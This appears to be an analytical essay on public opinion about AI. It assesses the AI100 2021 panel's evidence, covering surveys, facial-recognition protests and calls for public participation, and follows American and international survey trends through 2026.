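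The omission also weakens the economic analysis, because statistics on pay and output do not measure how hard people work. Suppose a warehouse uses AI to make its staff move faster, and output rises from 100 to 105 while hours stay the same and wages stay at 60. Productivity rises by 5 percent, the labor share falls from 60 to about 57 percent, and no one loses a job. The higher productivity figure looks like progress even if the whole gain comes from more tiring work.

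## Surveys, public protest and the question of trust

The 2021 panel had much less data on public opinion than on jobs and productivity, for which governments publish regular figures. The panel wrote in AI100's *SQ6. How has public sentiment towards AI evolved* that public understanding had broadened since 2016 and was starting to move beyond fears of robot overlords. Many people now worried more about social and economic harm, such as discrimination, inequality, and the loss or exploitation of labor. The panel also noted much discussion of surveillance, manipulation and disinformation.

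The panel cited no survey that asked people the same question in both 2016 and 2021. It relied on measures of attention to AI, two one-time surveys, and some well-known protests and disputes. AI100 also points to how the 2016 and 2021 reports use words such as "bias", "privacy" and "safety", but that is evidence about the experts who wrote the reports rather than the public. The 2016 panel had already discussed discrimination and job loss at length, so the experts' emphasis may have changed more than their list of concerns.

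### Counts of attention

Members of the US Congress mentioned AI-related words more than ten times as often in the 2017–18 session as in earlier sessions. Web searches for "machine learning" roughly doubled after 2016. The panel took this evidence from the 2019 AI Index.

Both figures measure attention, not approval or disapproval. A senator who wants more money for AI research adds as much to the count as one who wants to ban facial recognition. A tenfold increase can also start from a small number, such as a rise from 20 mentions to 200. The search figure is even less informative about public worry, because "machine learning" is a technical term. Students looking for a course would search for it, but a truck driver worried about self-driving vehicles probably wouldn't.

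### Surveys before the 2021 report

The larger of the panel's two surveys came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Between October 2019 and March 2020, its researchers asked adults in 20 countries and territories whether the development of AI had been mostly good or mostly bad for society. They published the results in September 2020. A median of 53 percent answered "good" and 33 percent answered "bad."

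Opinion was most favorable in Asia. In Singapore, 72 percent of people said AI had been good for society, as did 69 percent in South Korea and 65 percent in Japan. Americans were almost evenly split, with 47 percent saying good and 44 percent bad, while in France 37 percent said good and 47 percent bad. AI100 described opinion as largely positive in Asia and as divided and more skeptical in the West. That is broadly right, although 60 percent of people in both Spain and Sweden said AI had been good. The panel added that men were far more positive than women and that education made a significant difference, while age and politics mattered less.

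The other survey covered only the United States. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, had the polling firm YouGov question 2,000 adults in June 2018, and published the results in January 2019. Of those surveyed, 41 percent supported the development of AI and 22 percent opposed it, with the rest neutral or unsure. Support was 57 percent among college graduates, 29 percent among people with no more than a high school education, and 35 percent among women. People with high incomes or experience with technology were more supportive.

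Zhang and Dafoe also asked how important it was to manage various problems with AI. Surveillance, fake online content, cyberattacks and data privacy ranked near the top. This is probably the best support for the panel's description of what people cared about, at least in one country. But this survey and Pew's are both cross-sectional, so neither can show that these worries had overtaken others since 2016.

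Researchers at Google published a survey in 2021 with the same limitation but a different mix of countries. Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues questioned 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. They sorted people's feelings about AI into four themes (exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic), and the balance differed by country. They also found strong support for developing AI responsibly. Google has an obvious interest in the subject, but its four themes leave room for people who find AI both useful and worrying, unlike Pew's choice between good and bad.

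The surveys asked different questions, so their results do not form a reliable trend. In the United States, 41 percent expressed support for AI in 2018, 47 percent called it good for society in 2019–20, and 18 percent felt more excited than concerned in 2021. The last figure does not necessarily show that opinion collapsed, because it comes from a different Pew survey in which 45 percent chose the middle option, "equally concerned and excited". Many of them might have called AI good for society if Pew had asked the older question.

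### Facial recognition and Google's ethics team

The panel's clearest evidence of public feeling was the movement against police use of facial recognition, which AI100 says reached its greatest influence in the summer of 2020, after protests against police violence and racism. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced some kind of pause. This is good evidence that the pressure mattered, because companies do not usually turn down customers without a reason. It is weaker evidence of how many people shared the protesters' views, because a small, organized group can sometimes influence a company that cares about its reputation. Smaller suppliers had filled the gap within a year, according to a news article the panel cited.

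The protests may also have had more to do with the police than with AI. Someone who distrusts the police has reason to oppose giving them any powerful new tool, but may still be happy to unlock a phone with facial recognition. A pollster could test this by asking about the same software used by the police, an airport and a hospital. If most of the opposition disappeared outside policing, AI would not be the main cause. But the panel also noted resistance to indiscriminate facial recognition in Europe, China and the United Kingdom, so anger at American police can't be the whole explanation.

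Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. Gebru left in December 2020 after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The panel wrote that Google's public credibility on ethics "took a hit". It cited press reports for this, not polls, and the damage may have been mostly among researchers and others who follow the industry closely.

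### What people hear about AI

The panel also considered where people get their ideas about AI. Recent media coverage had focused on harms such as bias, disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). In 2020, some coverage shifted to uses of AI against the pandemic, such as forecasting the spread of infection. Such shifts could change what people mention to pollsters even if their attitudes stay the same.

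People were also less aware of AI's existing benefits than of promised breakthroughs in medicine and transport. AI100's examples were translation, satellite navigation, web search and spam filters, which many people use without thinking of them as AI. This could make people's opinion of AI more negative than their own experience would justify. For example, someone might blame AI for deepfakes but not credit it for their spam filter, which they see as just part of their email.

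The panel was wary of companies as a source of information about AI. Much of their message was about "AI for good" and "responsible AI", which raised concerns about ethics-washing, where a company talks about ethics to keep regulators and critics away. The panel also objected to talk of an AI race between the United States and China, or of a contest between AI and humanity, because it thought such language encouraged people to believe that technology develops by itself and nobody can steer it.

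The panel thought some fears about AI were about things that technology companies do with or without it. A weather app, for example, can sell its users' location data using an ordinary database. People who blame AI for this are still right that it does harm, and AI can make the data more valuable by extracting more from it. The distinction matters for policy because a ban on AI would not stop the sale of data. The panel wanted researchers to help the public tell AI from other software, but warned against pretending that AI is separate from the companies and platforms that shape it.

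### Participation and trust

AI100 said that AI researchers had not engaged enough with the public. It recommended the example of climate scientists, who had at first been reluctant to talk to politicians and journalists but had made great progress over the previous decade. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because US opinion on climate change remained sharply divided by party even though climate scientists became much better at explaining their work.

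The panel's most important recommendation was to go beyond educating the public and include people in the conversation. It pointed out that groups face very different risks from AI and stand to gain or lose different amounts, and that experts have no neutral view of AI to teach. This is a substantial change from the 2016 report, whose panel had hoped for an open-minded public and treated suspicion mainly as an obstacle.

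Education helps when people distrust a system because they misunderstand it, but it does little when they understand the system and have good reason to distrust it. Suppose a city wants software to decide which applicants get public housing first. If officials consult tenants before buying it, they may learn that the city's records contain old errors and that applicants need a way to appeal. They can then correct the records, add an appeal or abandon the plan. If they wait until the contract is signed, they can do little except try to persuade people to accept the software. Involving people early gives developers a chance to make the system trustworthy, and people who trust it for that reason are more likely to keep trusting it after its first mistake.

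The people who attend a public meeting may not be typical of those an AI system affects, and a company can consult people and then ignore them, which would be another form of ethics-washing. The panel acknowledged that it was still unclear which kinds of engagement work and who was being left out.

Deliberative polling tries to solve the first problem. Organizers give a sample of people balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, and then record their views. Stanford FSI, an institute for international studies, describes a November 2025 forum where 503 people from the United States and India considered how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The results describe what people think after learning about a subject, which may be very different from what the wider public thinks. Deliberation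 also does not settle who makes the decision afterwards. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Landemore, offers a plan for including the public, in response to technology leaders who keep saying that "we" must decide AI's future.

### American opinion since 2021

Every year since November 2021, Pew has asked Americans the same question: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The panel lacked this kind of record. The series began two months after the 2021 report came out, so it can't be used to test the panel's claim about the previous five years, but it gives a good picture of attitudes since then.

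*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published in August, presents the latest results, from a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June.

| Year | More excited, all adults (%) | More concerned, all adults (%) | More concerned, ages 18–29 (%) | More concerned, ages 50–64 (%) | More concerned, ages 65+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 37 | 31 | 41 | 43 |
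| 2022 | 15 | 38 | 29 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 10 | 52 | 42 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 11 | 51 | 39 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 9 | 52 | 55 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the overall increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known. The overall level has hardly changed since then. The difference between 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026 could be chance, given a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points in the latest survey alone. Pew ran the survey entirely online until 2024, when it began interviewing some people by phone, but that change came too late to explain the 2023 increase.

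Overall concern has held steady, but it has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, to 55 percent. Among those aged 50 to 64, it has fallen by 12 points since 2023. In 2021 the oldest group was 12 points more concerned than the youngest, and by 2026 the gap was only 4 points. Figures for single age groups come from fewer people and are less precise, but the rise among the young is too large to dismiss.

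McClain and Park's findings also weaken the idea that people will worry less once they know AI better. In 2018, Americans with experience of technology were more supportive of AI. McClain and Park report that most adults under 30 now use chatbots, yet this age group is the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves. Young people are also as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

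Jobs are a large part of the concern. In 2026, 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and only 5 percent expected more. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent. Job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern in 2021, which fits the panel's account of that year. The rise among young adults came while firms were hiring fewer of them in occupations exposed to AI, but the surveys don't show whether people are reacting to their own experience, the news or something else.

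Other polls show similar results, although the exact numbers depend heavily on the question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five high-quality American surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people choose it, and only 9 percent gave a positive answer in both Pew's survey and one by Gallup. The negative balance is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

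An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, was instead about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans held that view. A person can hold it without opposing AI, since they may want the technology but also want more time to prepare for it.

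### Opinion in other countries

Americans' views of AI are not typical of the world. In Ipsos surveys reproduced in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, the average share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. Southeast Asian countries were consistently the most optimistic, while North America and Europe had lower expectations. The regional pattern that Pew found in 2019–20 has therefore lasted through the arrival of generative AI. However, Ipsos recruits online, and its samples in poorer countries overrepresent urban, educated and well-off people, who are the most likely to be enthusiastic about AI. Sampling may explain some of the gap between regions.

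Trust in government follows a similar pattern. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, against an average of 54 percent across the countries surveyed. This is relevant to the panel's argument about trust, because people can be wary of AI for reasons that have little to do with the technology. An American who thinks a chatbot is useful might still worry if no one seems able to make its developer behave well.

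### The 2026 panel on the public's say

The 2021 panel asked for more public participation, but the 2026 panel found little. One of the twelve takeaways that Smith lists from the 2026 report is that AI is reshaping billions of lives while the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy it. A press release on the report, idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), adds that the rise of generative AI is strengthening public demands for a say. According to the Stanford HAI website's summary of a Financial Times article, the 2026 panel also argues that deploying AI is a collective choice, not a technological inevitability. The 2021 panel made a similar point when it criticized talk of an AI race and technological determinism.

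The 2021 panel described a public that was leaving science fiction behind for more immediate concerns, whereas the 2026 panel wrote that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging and that existing ethical concerns also need more attention. The shift in public concern between 2016 and 2021, if it happened, may therefore have been temporary. Worries about powerful AI and about jobs can also grow together, and a survey that records only each person's main concern would miss this.

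The 2026 panel noted a growing backlash in the United States against data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Constantin reports that in November 2026 American voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. As with facial recognition in 2020, people may not have been objecting to AI itself. Data centers use a lot of electricity and water, and a resident may vote against one mainly out of concern about utility bills.
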